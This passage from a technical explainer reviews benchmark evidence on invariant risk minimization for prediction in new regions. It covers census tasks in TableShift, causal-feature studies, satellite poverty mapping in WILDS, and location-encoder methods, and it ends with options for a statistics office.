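Holding out one region at a time, mentioned earlier as a way to choose settings, also comes closest to testing a model in a new place. The office should compare the result with that of a model trained on other households from the omitted region, because a loss of accuracy alone can be misleading. In the rent example, the rule that uses only schooling has a larger error in the noisier region, but a local model that uses only schooling does no better there, so the rule has transferred perfectly. In the example with a changed effect and a noise variance of 10, a model trained in A has an error of 11 in B, while a local model has an error of 10, which is a relative regret of 10%.

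Repeating this for every region shows the average and worst-case losses. Neighbouring states may share prices, laws and industries, so leaving out one state at a time can make prediction in a new place look easier than it will be. Leaving out a whole group of similar states is a harder test. If the new place is as different from the training regions as Puerto Rico is from California, the results for the least typical regions will be the most useful.

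## Results on census, health, education and voting data

Researchers have tested IRM on real survey and administrative data in much the same way, by keeping some environments out of training and measuring accuracy there. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on the 15 yes-or-no tasks of TableShift. IRM needs at least two training environments, which ten of the tasks have. The researchers ran it on nine of these, leaving out ASSISTments because its more than 700 training schools made methods like IRM impractical.

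For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the model that was most accurate on validation data from the training environments. For IRM, they searched over the underlying neural network's settings and took the penalty ranges from DomainBed, because they knew of no earlier use of such methods on tabular data.

### IRM's scores in TableShift

Three of the nine tasks require prediction in a new part of the United States, as in the statistics office's problem. The income and food stamp tasks use the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, and divide the country into census divisions, groups of neighbouring states. The new place for the income task is New England. The voting task uses election surveys, and its new place is the South. The voting task has only 4,159 training cases, while the income task has about 1.26 million.

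The shift gaps given at the start (−1.25 points for income, −2.39 for food stamps and −2.58 for voting) are for XGBoost or LightGBM, two tree-based methods, whichever had the higher validation accuracy. The income and voting gaps match LightGBM's scores, and XGBoost lost more on both tasks. The table gives in-domain accuracy and then out-of-domain accuracy, in per cent. "Majority guess" always predicts the more common outcome in training, and its accuracy follows from the published outcome shares.

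| Task (what changes) | Majority guess | XGBoost | Plain neural network | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (region) | 67.9 / 60.2 | 82.1 / 79.2 | 82.8 / 81.3 | 75.6 / 69.9 |
| Food stamps (region) | 80.9 / 78.0 | 84.4 / 82.0 | 84.1 / 81.5 | 81.2 / 79.5 |
| Voting (region) | 80.4 / 75.4 | 89.8 / 85.1 | 89.2 / 86.0 | 80.4 / 75.8 |
| Low college completion (type of college) | 87.3 / 68.9 | 94.2 / 83.0 | 94.7 / 84.5 | 87.9 / 74.6 |
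| Hospital readmission (source of admission) | 58.4 / 50.6 | 65.1 / 60.5 | 64.8 / 61.2 | 59.5 / 55.0 |
| Diabetes (race) | 87.3 / 82.6 | 87.7 / 83.2 | 87.7 / 83.2 | 87.3 / 82.6 |
| Unemployment (education) | 96.6 / 94.8 | 97.3 / 96.1 | 97.3 / 96.0 | 96.6 / 94.8 |
| Death in intensive care (insurance) | 91.5 / 87.6 | 92.7 / 88.2 | 91.2 / 87.7 | 91.5 / 87.6 |
| Long stay in intensive care (insurance) | 60.2 / 54.4 | 71.0 / 66.9 | 59.9 / 54.4 | 60.1 / 54.4 |

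IRM never beats the plain network out of domain. On the geographic tasks, it trails by 11.4 points for income, 2.0 for food stamps and 10.2 for voting. Its accuracy equals that of always guessing the majority class on diabetes, unemployment and death in intensive care, and is within 0.4 points of it on voting and length of stay.

IRM's in-domain scores suggest that something went wrong in training. At 0.1, the lowest penalty weight in the search, IRM is almost the same as ERM. The selection rule favours in-domain accuracy, so a successful search should have returned a model about as accurate in-domain as the plain network. Instead, its model was 7.2 points less accurate on income and 8.8 points less on voting. Adversarial matching reached the network's 89.2% on the voting data, so the data don't explain IRM's lower score there. The penalty may have pushed many of the models towards a constant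 output, as happened in some of the image experiments.

So these scores are better evidence that IRM is hard to train on tabular data than that invariant relations are useless for prediction. That difficulty is still a reason for an office to be wary of IRM, since the office would face the same problem with less expertise. Each score comes from a single search. Gardner and colleagues repeated the search with new random seeds for five models on three tasks and found little variation, but they did not include IRM.

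### Whether robust methods narrow the gap

Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that some robust methods have smaller shift gaps than ordinary models, but only because they are less accurate in-domain. A model can narrow its gap by doing worse on familiar cases, without doing any better on new ones. In food stamp prediction, for example, IRM's gap is −1.7 points and the plain network's is −2.6, but the network is more accurate both in-domain and out of domain.

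Food stamps is the only one of the nine tasks on which IRM has the smaller gap of the two. The published averages suggest a more general pattern because they cover different tasks. The averages for ordinary models include ASSISTments, where the plain network's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 58.3%, while the averages for IRM and similar methods leave it out. The comparison changes when every method's average covers the same nine tasks:

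| Method | Published average, in-domain / out-of-domain | Published gap | Average over nine shared tasks | Gap on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (tree-based) | 86.2 / 79.4 | −6.8 | 85.3 / 81.8 | −3.5 |
| XGBoost | 85.7 / 78.3 | −7.4 | 84.9 / 80.5 | −4.5 |
| Plain neural network | 84.5 / 77.4 | −7.1 | 83.5 / 79.5 | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 / 79.1 | −4.1 | 83.2 / 79.1 | −4.1 |
| IRM | 80.0 / 74.9 | −5.1 | 80.0 / 74.9 | −5.1 |
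| REx | 78.6 / 72.0 | −6.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 | −6.6 |

On the shared tasks, none of the seven methods that use environment labels had a smaller average gap than the plain network. IRM therefore lost in-domain accuracy without becoming more stable. CatBoost, which does not use environments, had the highest out-of-domain accuracy and the smallest gap in the table.

### Causal features against all features

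The other large study of these data depends much less on whether IRM trains well. Nastl and Hardt trained ordinary models on different sets of columns to test whether models that use only causes of the outcome do better in new places. They used 14 of the TableShift tasks and added two, on poverty and health care use.

They sorted the columns by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and the advice of a medical practitioner. Their income task shows how the sorting worked:

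| Group | Rule for inclusion | Examples for income |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4 columns) | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Arguably causal (15 columns, including the 4 above) | May affect the outcome, even if the effect is uncertain or also runs the other way | Schooling, occupation, hours of work, state |
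| Anti-causal (3 columns) | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue | Public insurance for people on low incomes, insurance bought directly, looking for work |
| Other (5 columns) | No clear direct link | Marital status, insurance through an employer, survey year |

Schooling is only arguably causal because people also need a certain income to pay for college. For reasons like this, the strict causal group leaves out many real causes, so Nastl and Hardt intended the broader group to contain, ideally, every causal parent in the data.

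For each set of columns, they trained up to 23 kinds of model with 50 combinations of settings each, for 42,000 models in total. They kept the version of each kind that was most accurate on validation data from the training environments. They then compared the sets of columns by the best combinations of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy these models achieved.

Models with all the columns had the highest in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy on all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal columns did at least as well as those with only the strictly causal columns on every task. On seven tasks, models with only the strictly causal columns did little more than predict the majority outcome.

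The causal columns did not make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, models trained on them had a significantly larger shift gap than models trained on all the columns. Their gap was smaller on only one task, death in intensive care, where they predicted the majority outcome. On 15 of the 16 tasks, the gap with the arguably causal columns was statistically indistinguishable from the gap with all the columns.

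The comparison with the arguably causal columns is more informative than the one with the strict set. The strict set fails partly because it lacks information, as age, sex, race and birthplace are not expected to predict income well. But the arguably causal set also includes schooling, occupation and hours of work. If the remaining columns hurt prediction in new places, dropping them should at least have reduced the loss of accuracy, and it did not noticeably do so.

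The comparison slightly favours the full set of columns, because models using it had more tuning. Nastl and Hardt added the best results from TableShift to their own, and those results came from models with all the columns. This could matter where the sets are nearly tied, but it probably doesn't explain the large differences on tasks such as income.

#### Effects of the outcome

Nastl and Hardt identified anti-causal columns in five tasks: income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty. Adding these columns to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks, although in theory anti-causal columns should harm predictions the most in a new place. Models that used only the anti-causal columns were no better in-domain than a constant prediction, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain.

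A column that is unreliable on its own can still help when combined with others. Public insurance for people on low incomes is not very informative about most households, but it may help distinguish two households with the same schooling and hours of work. Its link with income can also vary between regions without becoming misleading. For the same reason, ERM did better than the invariant rule in ordinary regions in the worked example with rent, and failed only when the link changed drastically.

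Some columns with no clear causal role also helped. When Nastl and Hardt removed them one at a time, out-of-domain accuracy on the income task fell noticeably without marital status, insurance through an employer or relationship to the head of the household. They suggest that such columns reflect a person's economic and social situation. If so, these columns partly stand in for causes that the survey does not record, and dropping them because they are not causes would lose that information.

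Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they knew the causal structure. They trained models on 1,000 cases and tested them after shifting one part of the system by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all the features gave the best accuracy unless a large shift affected only the anti-causal features, in which case using the causal features alone was more accurate.

#### IRM and other causal methods

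Eight of the tasks had at least two training environments with enough data for IRM and four related methods. These were REx, the information bottleneck version of IRM, CausIRL and AND-Mask. CausIRL matches the distribution of features across environments, and AND-Mask is designed to learn only patterns on which the environments agree.

None of the five methods did better on any of the eight tasks than ordinary models using the arguably causal columns. Their accuracy was typically between that of models using the strict causal set and models using the broader one, and on three tasks IRM's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of one of the two. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a representation similar to the hand-picked causes, or may simply predict poorly. IRM's TableShift scores often matched those from always guessing the majority class, which makes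 the second explanation more likely for several tasks. The two studies are not independent tests of IRM, because Nastl and Hardt built on the TableShift code and searched the same range of penalty weights.

Methods that search for causes directly did no better. Nastl and Hardt ran ICP on six tasks. On income, food stamps, college completion and hospital readmission, it found no subset of columns that was invariant across the training environments. On voting, it selected no causes. On unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week. The latter is a result of being unemployed rather than a cause. They also ran another algorithm on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and it selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

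ICP's failures on income and food stamps suggest that no set of census columns has an exactly invariant relation to the outcome, even across the training regions. But ICP is a strict test, and with 158,015 cases in its income data, it could detect differences too small to matter for prediction. IRM can in principle tolerate such differences.

#### Robustness tests and the exception

Sorting columns by hand is bound to produce some mistakes. To test whether these mattered, Nastl and Hardt removed each column in turn from the causal set and added single columns to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of columns for each of 14 tasks. These tests and the experiments on anti-causal columns took another 468,000 models. The conclusions also held when they weighted both outcomes equally in measuring accuracy.

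No tested subset significantly beat the full set of columns on any task except ASSISTments. This eases concern about sorting errors but doesn't rule out a better subset. The 23 income columns alone have about eight million subsets, and a random one usually discards useful columns along with any harmful ones.

The ASSISTments task is to predict whether pupils at a new school will answer questions correctly. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the same column, a code for the skill that each question tests, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of whether a pupil gets the answer right, so in the study's only real exception, removing a cause helped.

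Nastl and Hardt note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new one, but they don't otherwise explain the result. One possible reason is that a model learns little about skill codes that are rare in training and then predicts poorly where they are common. This could happen even if the causal relation were the same in every school. Detailed occupation codes might pose a similar risk for an office.

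### Whether these benchmarks can test invariance

These results are limited evidence about IRM, most simply because the geographic shifts are small. LightGBM loses only 1.25 points in New England, so a method that removed the whole loss would gain little. The loss on voting is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1.6 points. For tasks such as food stamps, where any region could reasonably serve as the new place, Gardner and colleagues tried different regions and kept the one with the largest loss, so the small shifts are not the result of picking easy regions.

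This objection is a better defense of the theory than a reason to use the method. Because the losses are small, the data cannot show how IRM would perform under a severe shift, and an office with data from most of a country may gain little from using IRM to make predictions for the rest.

Tree-based models are especially good on tables, while IRM needs a neural network, so the choice of model could explain some of IRM's poor results. It matters a lot in the task of predicting length of stay in intensive care. The data have 7,491 columns and 8,634 training cases, and the plain network did no better than the majority guess, so an IRM version of it had little chance of doing well. XGBoost was 12.5 points more accurate out of domain. But on income and voting, the plain network beat XGBoost in the new region, so the choice of model does not explain why IRM did worse there.

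Both studies also chose settings using data from the training environments, the rule that discarded the good IRM models on Colored MNIST. But the chosen IRM models were often much less accurate in-domain than ERM, which this rule should have prevented. The objection to this rule would be stronger if they had matched ERM's accuracy both in-domain and out of domain. A better rule might still have found models that were more accurate out of domain, but an office without outcome data from the new place would have trouble finding them too.

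#### Accuracy on the line

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious correlations, because they contain no shifts in which those correlations do harm. Such benchmarks can be recognised by "accuracy on the line", a strong tendency for models that are more accurate in-domain to also be more accurate out of domain.

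Colored MNIST has no such line, because using colour raises accuracy in training but lowers it in the test environment. If colour still helped in the test environment, models that used it would score higher in both, and a method that ignored colour would look worse even if it had fully achieved its aim.

The earlier paper *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of environments. In its version of Colored MNIST, ordinary methods do badly in the one environment where the link between colour and label is reversed. Adding a second reversed environment brings their worst accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy, while adding another environment with the usual link changes little. If a benchmark's training regions already cover the variety found in the new region,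 good results there may therefore hide a weakness that would appear in a more unusual region.

TableShift seems to show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher out-of-domain accuracy. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two over all tasks and models, but this mostly reflects some tasks being easier than others, whereas the argument concerns different models on the same task. On the income task, the published scores of the 19 methods have a correlation of 0.97, mostly because IRM and REx score far below the rest in both places. The line still exists for income without those two methods, but it is weaker, with a correlation of 0.59.

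Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen and colleagues examined image data from DomainBed and WILDS and a collection of online comments, so applying the argument to tabular data is an inference. To illustrate the kind of shift they have in mind, the article describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays that learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

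These results are consistent with TableShift being a poor test of whether IRM removes spurious correlations, and with spurious correlations doing little harm in the moves that TableShift covers. The second conclusion matters more to an office whose move resembles those in the benchmark. For that office, a test with an artificial reversal would be less relevant, even though it would measure invariance better. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, similarly recommend choosing a method by the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, because they found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another.

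High average accuracy can hide failures in particular groups. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases in which models with higher in-domain accuracy had lower out-of-domain accuracy, the reverse of the usual pattern. They found such groups, which sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Such a search could find some groups by chance, but the ones it found also had recognisable common content. In census data, a model that does well in New England overall could fail for a particular group, such as renters in expensive cities, and TableShift's overall accuracies would not show it.

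Nastl and Hardt think the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods, who should provide real data on which the methods succeed. They also suggest where to look for such data. In one hospital data set, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to decide who could safely stay at home would dangerously underestimate the risk to patients with asthma. In another case, a hospital changed its records system, and models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, while models that used broader clinical concepts held up well. In both cases, an identifiable change in practice or recording breaks the old relation, which is quite different from moving a model to a neighbouring group of states.

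### Label shift or concept shift

TableShift and WhyShift appear to disagree about why accuracy falls. TableShift found that the shift gap grows with the change in how common the outcome is, with a correlation of about 0.7. This change and in-domain accuracy together explained over 99% of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy. TableShift found no clear link between the gap and its measure of concept shift, whereas WhyShift attributed most large losses to concept shift.

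Part of the disagreement comes from how TableShift measures concept shift. Gardner and colleagues train a neural network in the old environment, feed it inputs from both environments, and compare the distributions of its internal features. The calculation never uses outcomes from the new environment, so it measures how much the inputs differ and cannot detect a change in the outcome for the same inputs. This may explain its 0.99 correlation with their measure of covariate shift, although two intensive-care tasks with very large values on both measures also dominate that figure. Gardner and colleagues call the measures approximate and the analysis exploratory.

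A single change can also produce both label shift and concept shift. Suppose that 20% of households in the old region receive food stamps, and that a more generous eligibility rule raises the share to 30% in a new region with exactly the same mix of households. TableShift's measure would show a label shift, and WhyShift's method would attribute any resulting loss to concept shift, because households with the same characteristics now have a different chance of receiving the benefit. If the share instead rose to 30% only because the new region had more poor households, TableShift's measure would show the same label shift, but WhyShift's method would attribute the loss to covariate shift.

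TableShift's task on public health insurance probably combines these changes. The training data cover people without disabilities, 22.4% of whom have public insurance. The new environment consists of people with disabilities, 63.6% of whom do. Calling this difference label shift is correct but doesn't explain it. Many people with disabilities have lower incomes, but disability can also qualify a person for public insurance directly, so two people with the same income may differ in their coverage.

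The link between label shift and the gap also has an arithmetical cause. In all 15 TableShift tasks, the more common outcome in training makes up a smaller share of the new environment. Always guessing that outcome therefore becomes less accurate, by between 1.8 points for unemployment and 41.2 points for public insurance. Any model that leans towards the common outcome shares some of this loss, even if it has learned the right relation. For income, the share of people above the threshold rises from 32.1% to 39.8%, which makes the outcome harder to guess even if no relation changes.

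The studies also looked at different drops in performance. WhyShift's figures cover drops of more than eight points, often after training on a single state. TableShift's largest drops come mainly from moves between schools, lenders' risk groups, or people with and without disabilities, and its geographic gaps are all below three points. Neither study shows what causes a drop of one or two points between neighbouring parts of a country. Finding out would require applying WhyShift's kind of comparison, which uses outcomes from both places, to TableShift's geographic tasks.

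## Results on poverty maps and satellite images

Predicting wealth in a new country is a harder test for a model than predicting in a new part of the United States, and the need for such predictions is greater. In most African countries, at least four years pass between national surveys of consumption or household assets. Satellites photograph all of these countries, so researchers train models to estimate wealth from images where surveys exist and apply them where surveys don't. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes this task, called PovertyMap, as one of ten data sets in a benchmark of natural shifts. The researchers chose data sets on which ordinary models lose a lot of accuracy.

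PovertyMap covers 19,669 survey sites, each a village or an urban neighbourhood, in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. The input is a satellite image about 6.7 km across, with seven channels from the Landsat satellites and one for night-time light. The outcome is a wealth index that combines households' answers about what they own. The dataset has five different splits of the countries. Each uses about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries for training, four or five other countries for choosing settings, and another four or five for testing.

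The score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one computed across urban sites and the other across rural sites. Urban sites are much richer than rural ones on average, so a model can reach a high overall correlation just by telling the two apart.

### What an image can show

A Landsat pixel is 30 metres across, larger than most houses, so it averages the colours of roofs, yards and trees. Larger features such as roads, fields and the extent of a town are still visible. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reviews a network that was trained to predict night light from daytime images and learned to recognise roads and urban areas in them. No image shows who owns a phone or a television, or how neighbours differ.

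To protect privacy, the survey organisers also shift the published locations by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside. Each image extends only 3.4 km from its centre in each direction, so some rural villages may lie outside the image meant to show them.

Roofs and lights are largely effects of wealth, so their link with wealth can vary, just as the link between rent and income can. In Kenya and Uganda, metal roofs indicate richer households and thatched roofs poorer ones, but Koh and colleagues warn that metal may be a sign of poverty elsewhere. How green the fields look depends on climate and crop as well as on the farmers' wealth. A paved road may reflect government spending more than local incomes. Night light is also too dim and uniform in the poorest regions to separate poor villages from very poor ones, as Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) point out in *A satellite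 foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*. Yet Koh and colleagues also list roof type and paved roads among the signals that probably do carry over between countries, so even people who know these data well can't easily say which features are spurious.

Countries also differ in average wealth, from about −0.4 to 0.8 on PovertyMap's index. As with food stamps, this label shift can lead IRM to reject a feature that depends on the outcome in the same way everywhere. Suppose wealth has variance 1 within each country, and an image feature equals wealth plus noise with variance 1. The best estimate of a site's wealth is then halfway between the feature and the country's average. If two sites have identical images, the estimate is 0.6 higher for a site in the richest country than for one in the poorest.

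In the same example, an ERM model trained in countries with average wealth 0 would predict an average of −0.2 for the country whose true average is −0.4. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026), a study of refugee and displacement camps and the communities around them, found such shrinkage towards the training average and describes it as common in wealth models based on satellite images.

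### IRM's scores on PovertyMap

Koh and colleagues treated each training country as an environment and compared ERM with IRM, CORAL and group DRO. The table gives average correlations over the five splits, with standard deviations:

| Method | All sites, training countries | All sites, new countries | Worse of urban and rural, training countries | Worse of urban and rural, new countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
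| ERM | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.06 |
| IRM | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.57 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| CORAL | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 0.44 ± 0.06 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.54 ± 0.11 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |

The spreads are large mainly because some groups of countries are harder to predict than others, so the ranges would overlap even if one method were slightly better in every split. But IRM's average is no higher than ERM's in any column.

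This result is stronger evidence against IRM than its TableShift scores, partly because ERM's predictions were worse in new countries, which left a real loss for IRM to recover. Koh and colleagues measured the loss by training another ERM model on the same number of images, drawn from all the countries. In the test countries, the correlation between its predictions and measured wealth was 0.60 for rural sites and 0.65 for urban ones, compared with 0.46 and 0.59 for the model that had never seen those countries. At rural sites, the share of variation in wealth that the predictions account for (the squared correlation) therefore fell from 36% to 21%. IRM recovered none of this loss.

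Second, the researchers chose settings on countries outside the training data, so the selection rule did not favour models that do well only in the training countries. They still selected λ = 1, the lowest penalty weight they tried. IRM was slightly ahead of ERM in the countries used for this choice (0.53 against 0.51 in the worse area), but not in the test countries. The chosen model was probably close to ERM, and the search mainly shows that heavier penalties did not help.

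Theory gives little reason to expect better results. Even in the simple linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, 14 environments can rule out at most 13 independent spurious features, and a deep network that processes images is highly nonlinear.

Removing the night-light channel lowered ERM's correlation in new countries by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 at rural sites. Night light was therefore useful there despite its weaknesses, much as the anti-causal columns were in the census tasks, and a method that discarded it for being unstable would have made the predictions worse.

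In the WILDS benchmark, IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine data sets where Koh and colleagues ran it. The exception was a collection of online comments, where they attribute the gain to their code sampling rare groups more often.

### Land use across years and regions

The other satellite task in WILDS, called FMoW, is to assign an image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Models train on images from before 2013 and face images from 2016 onwards. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

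| Method | Accuracy, all regions | Accuracy, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.0 ± 0.55% | 32.3 ± 1.25% |
| IRM | 50.8 ± 0.13% | 30.0 ± 1.37% |
| CORAL | 50.5 ± 0.36% | 31.7 ± 1.24% |
| Group DRO | 52.1 ± 0.50% | 30.8 ± 0.81% |

Every method did worst on Africa. ERM correctly classified 69.1% of African images from the training years, so the failure appears only when the period changes as well. A lack of data can't fully explain it, because ERM reached 59.1% in Oceania, which supplies only 1,641 of the 76,863 training images, compared with Africa's 1,582. Koh and colleagues suspect that African infrastructure is less like that of the data-rich regions and may have changed faster. The mix of building types also differs, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

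This result matters less than PovertyMap's for an office that wants to predict in a new place. The training environments were years, so the penalty compared years rather than regions, and all five regions appeared in the training data. The regions are also very broad, and *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) cautions that results for them may hide worse accuracy in smaller areas.

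### Giving the model its location

IRM tries to remove whatever is specific to a place. A more recent line of work does the opposite and tells the model where each image comes from. Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, tested this on both satellite tasks. A *location encoder* turns coordinates into numbers that a network can use easily. The simplest one in the paper outputs four:

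$$[\sin(\text{lon}),\ \cos(\text{lon}),\ \sin(\text{lat}),\ \cos(\text{lat})]$$

Longitudes of −180 and 180 degrees are the same line on the map, and with sines and cosines they get the same code. Crasto added locations to existing methods in three ways:

- **Conditioning.** A small network turns the four numbers into a summary of the location, which then adjusts how the model uses each image feature. The same roof colour can count for more in one place than in another. The summary must also predict the region, and errors in that prediction enter the training loss with a weight of 0.2.
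- **Weighted classifiers.** The model has a separate last layer for each training region. For a new image, it averages their predictions, with more weight on regions that it judges similar to the image's location.
- **New environments for IRM and CORAL.** SatCLIP, a pre-trained encoder, describes what a location typically looks like from above. A clustering algorithm groups similar locations, and each cluster becomes an environment in place of a continent or an urban or rural area.

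The table gives results on the test data, with standard errors for the worst group:

| Method | Land use, all | Land use, worst region | Wealth, all | Wealth, worse of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1% | 47.6 ± 0.9% | 0.78 | 0.45 ± 0.02 |
| ERM with coordinates as extra inputs | 66.7% | 47.5 ± 0.6% | 0.77 | 0.44 ± 0.03 |
| IRM | 64.7% | 48.4 ± 1.3% | 0.77 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |
| IRM with location clusters | 65.2% | 50.6 ± 0.8% | 0.76 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |
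| CORAL with location clusters | 66.2% | 50.1 ± 1.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 ± 0.05 |
| Conditioning on location | 66.9% | 51.8 ± 0.9% | 0.78 | 0.51 ± 0.04 |
| Classifiers weighted by location | 66.1% | 53.8 ± 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |

The land-use task used continents as environments, and IRM's accuracy in the worst region was about the same as ERM's. Redrawing the environments added 2.2 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors, and did not improve the wealth predictions. The wealth scores are weak evidence of how IRM performs across countries, because the only two environments in that task were urban and rural sites. Crasto also fixed λ at 0.1.

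Crasto's ERM scored 47.6% in the worst land-use region, 15 points more than ERM in the original benchmark, presumably because it started from CLIP, a much larger pre-trained network. No method in the table improves on ERM by half as much.

Crasto and Rolf later expanded the work under the title *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*. They added GeoCLIP, an encoder pre-trained to match photographs with places. Conditioning on its output raised the wealth correlation in the worse area to 0.57, close to the 0.60 that Koh and colleagues got by training on images from every country. The correlation fell to 0.43 when a learned code for "urban" or "rural" replaced the coordinates, so the gain depends on the location itself. Adding the task of predicting the region did not change the best wealth correlation. In the worst land-use region, weighted classifiers reached 55.8%.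 This version uses IRM only as a baseline, without coordinates.

One possible reason that feeding in the location works better than removing its influence is that images contain few features that meet IRM's condition. A model that takes location as an input can let what a metal roof indicates vary across the map. This requires only that the variation is gradual, so that nearby training sites are a good guide.

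PovertyMap suits that assumption because its splits assign countries at random, so most test countries probably have neighbours in the training data, and nearby sites tend to be similarly wealthy. Part of the gain may come from interpolating wealth across borders. In a country far from any survey, the model would receive coordinates unlike any in its training data, and its adjustments could be wrong in any direction. IRM doesn't depend on neighbours in this way, though that advantage is still theoretical.

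An office can't get both benefits by giving an IRM model coordinates as inputs, because coordinates reveal the environment just as a state column would. Crasto's version of IRM avoids this problem by using coordinates only to assign each training image to an environment.

### Other tests across countries in 2026

Recent studies that predict wealth rely on more data and better pre-training, and the two largest use no invariance penalty across countries. Zheng and colleagues pre-trained a network called Tempov on three million pairs of Landsat images. Each pair shows one place in two seasons of the same year, and the network learns to produce similar features for both. This method also looks for invariance, but it is safer than IRM because a village's wealth hardly changes between seasons, whereas nobody knows in advance which features have the same meaning in Mali and Kenya.

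They then trained Tempov on 42,993 survey sites in 34 African countries. When they left a country out of training, the squared correlation was above 0.65, compared with 0.68 for models trained inside the country. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similarly small drop on PovertyMap data, from a correlation of 0.868 on new sites in the training countries to 0.830 in ten held-out countries.

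These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because correlation ignores errors in the overall level. If wealth has variance 1 and a model overestimates every site by 0.5, the correlation doesn't change, but R², the share of variation explained after counting such errors, falls by 0.25. Zheng and colleagues conclude that Tempov largely preserves the ranking of places in an unseen country, but that the absolute levels it predicts are less reliable. A ranking is enough to decide which districts to help first, but counting the poor requires accurate levels.

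Models with a high R² still make large errors at individual sites. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries to predict a wealth index from 0 to 100. It reached an R² of 0.75, near the top of the published range. Yet the intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time had a median width of 28.7 points, wide enough to include both homes with few durable goods and homes with televisions and refrigerators. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's point predictions misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line as above it. Most of these tests held out neighbourhoods but not whole countries, so errors in a new country could be larger.

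Pettersson and colleagues simulated aid payments in 17 countries. They left each country out of training but used a small survey from that country to set the margins of error. The guarantee on these margins holds only if the survey sites resemble the places where the model will be used. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that it can fail. On 7,535 sites from the PovertyMap source data, margins set only on urban sites were too unreliable for rural ones, and vice versa.

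Nearly all of this evidence concerns assets. *Poverty Mapping* describes a study of 11 development indicators in four countries in which no single country had the most accurate predictions for all of them, so predicting one outcome well does not guarantee predicting another well. Zheng and colleagues would like to test income and consumption, the usual basis of official poverty statistics, but very few public surveys record these together with a location.

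## Choosing a method for prediction in a new place

An office that needs predictions for a region without outcome data can use methods other than ERM and IRM. The table lists the main options in a sensible order to try them.

| Option | What it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One well-tuned model on all columns | Households with the same inputs have about the same expected outcome everywhere | Outcomes from the training regions |
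| Anchor regression | The new region differs in the same ways as the training regions do, up to a chosen size | A linear model and several regions |
| Partial invariance | Some training regions share more stable relations with the new one than others do | A way to tell which regions are similar |
| Weighting the regions | Regions differ through many small random changes | Inputs from the new region |
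| Adapting to labelled cases | What the model learned elsewhere is a useful start | A few dozen to a few thousand outcomes from the new region |
| IRM | Some features have the same relation to the outcome everywhere | Many regions that differ in the ways that matter |

### A well-tuned model on all features

The first model to try is a tree-based one such as XGBoost or LightGBM, trained on every column that is also available for the new region. In the census tasks, ordinary models trained on all the columns were hard to beat.

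Nastl and Hardt suggest a possible explanation. Suppose every place is a positive reweighting of every other, meaning that we can turn one population into another by multiplying the frequency of each kind of case by some positive number. They observe that the classifier with the fewest errors in one place then has the fewest errors in every other. A model that comes close to the best classifier where it was trained would come close to it everywhere.

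Whether this is true depends on what the weights depend on. Let $p(1\mid x)$ be the chance of a positive outcome in the old place and $w(x,y)$ the weight on cases with inputs $x$ and outcome $y$. The chance in the new place is

$$q(1\mid x) = \frac{w(x,1)\,p(1\mid x)}{w(x,1)\,p(1\mid x) + w(x,0)\,p(0\mid x)}$$

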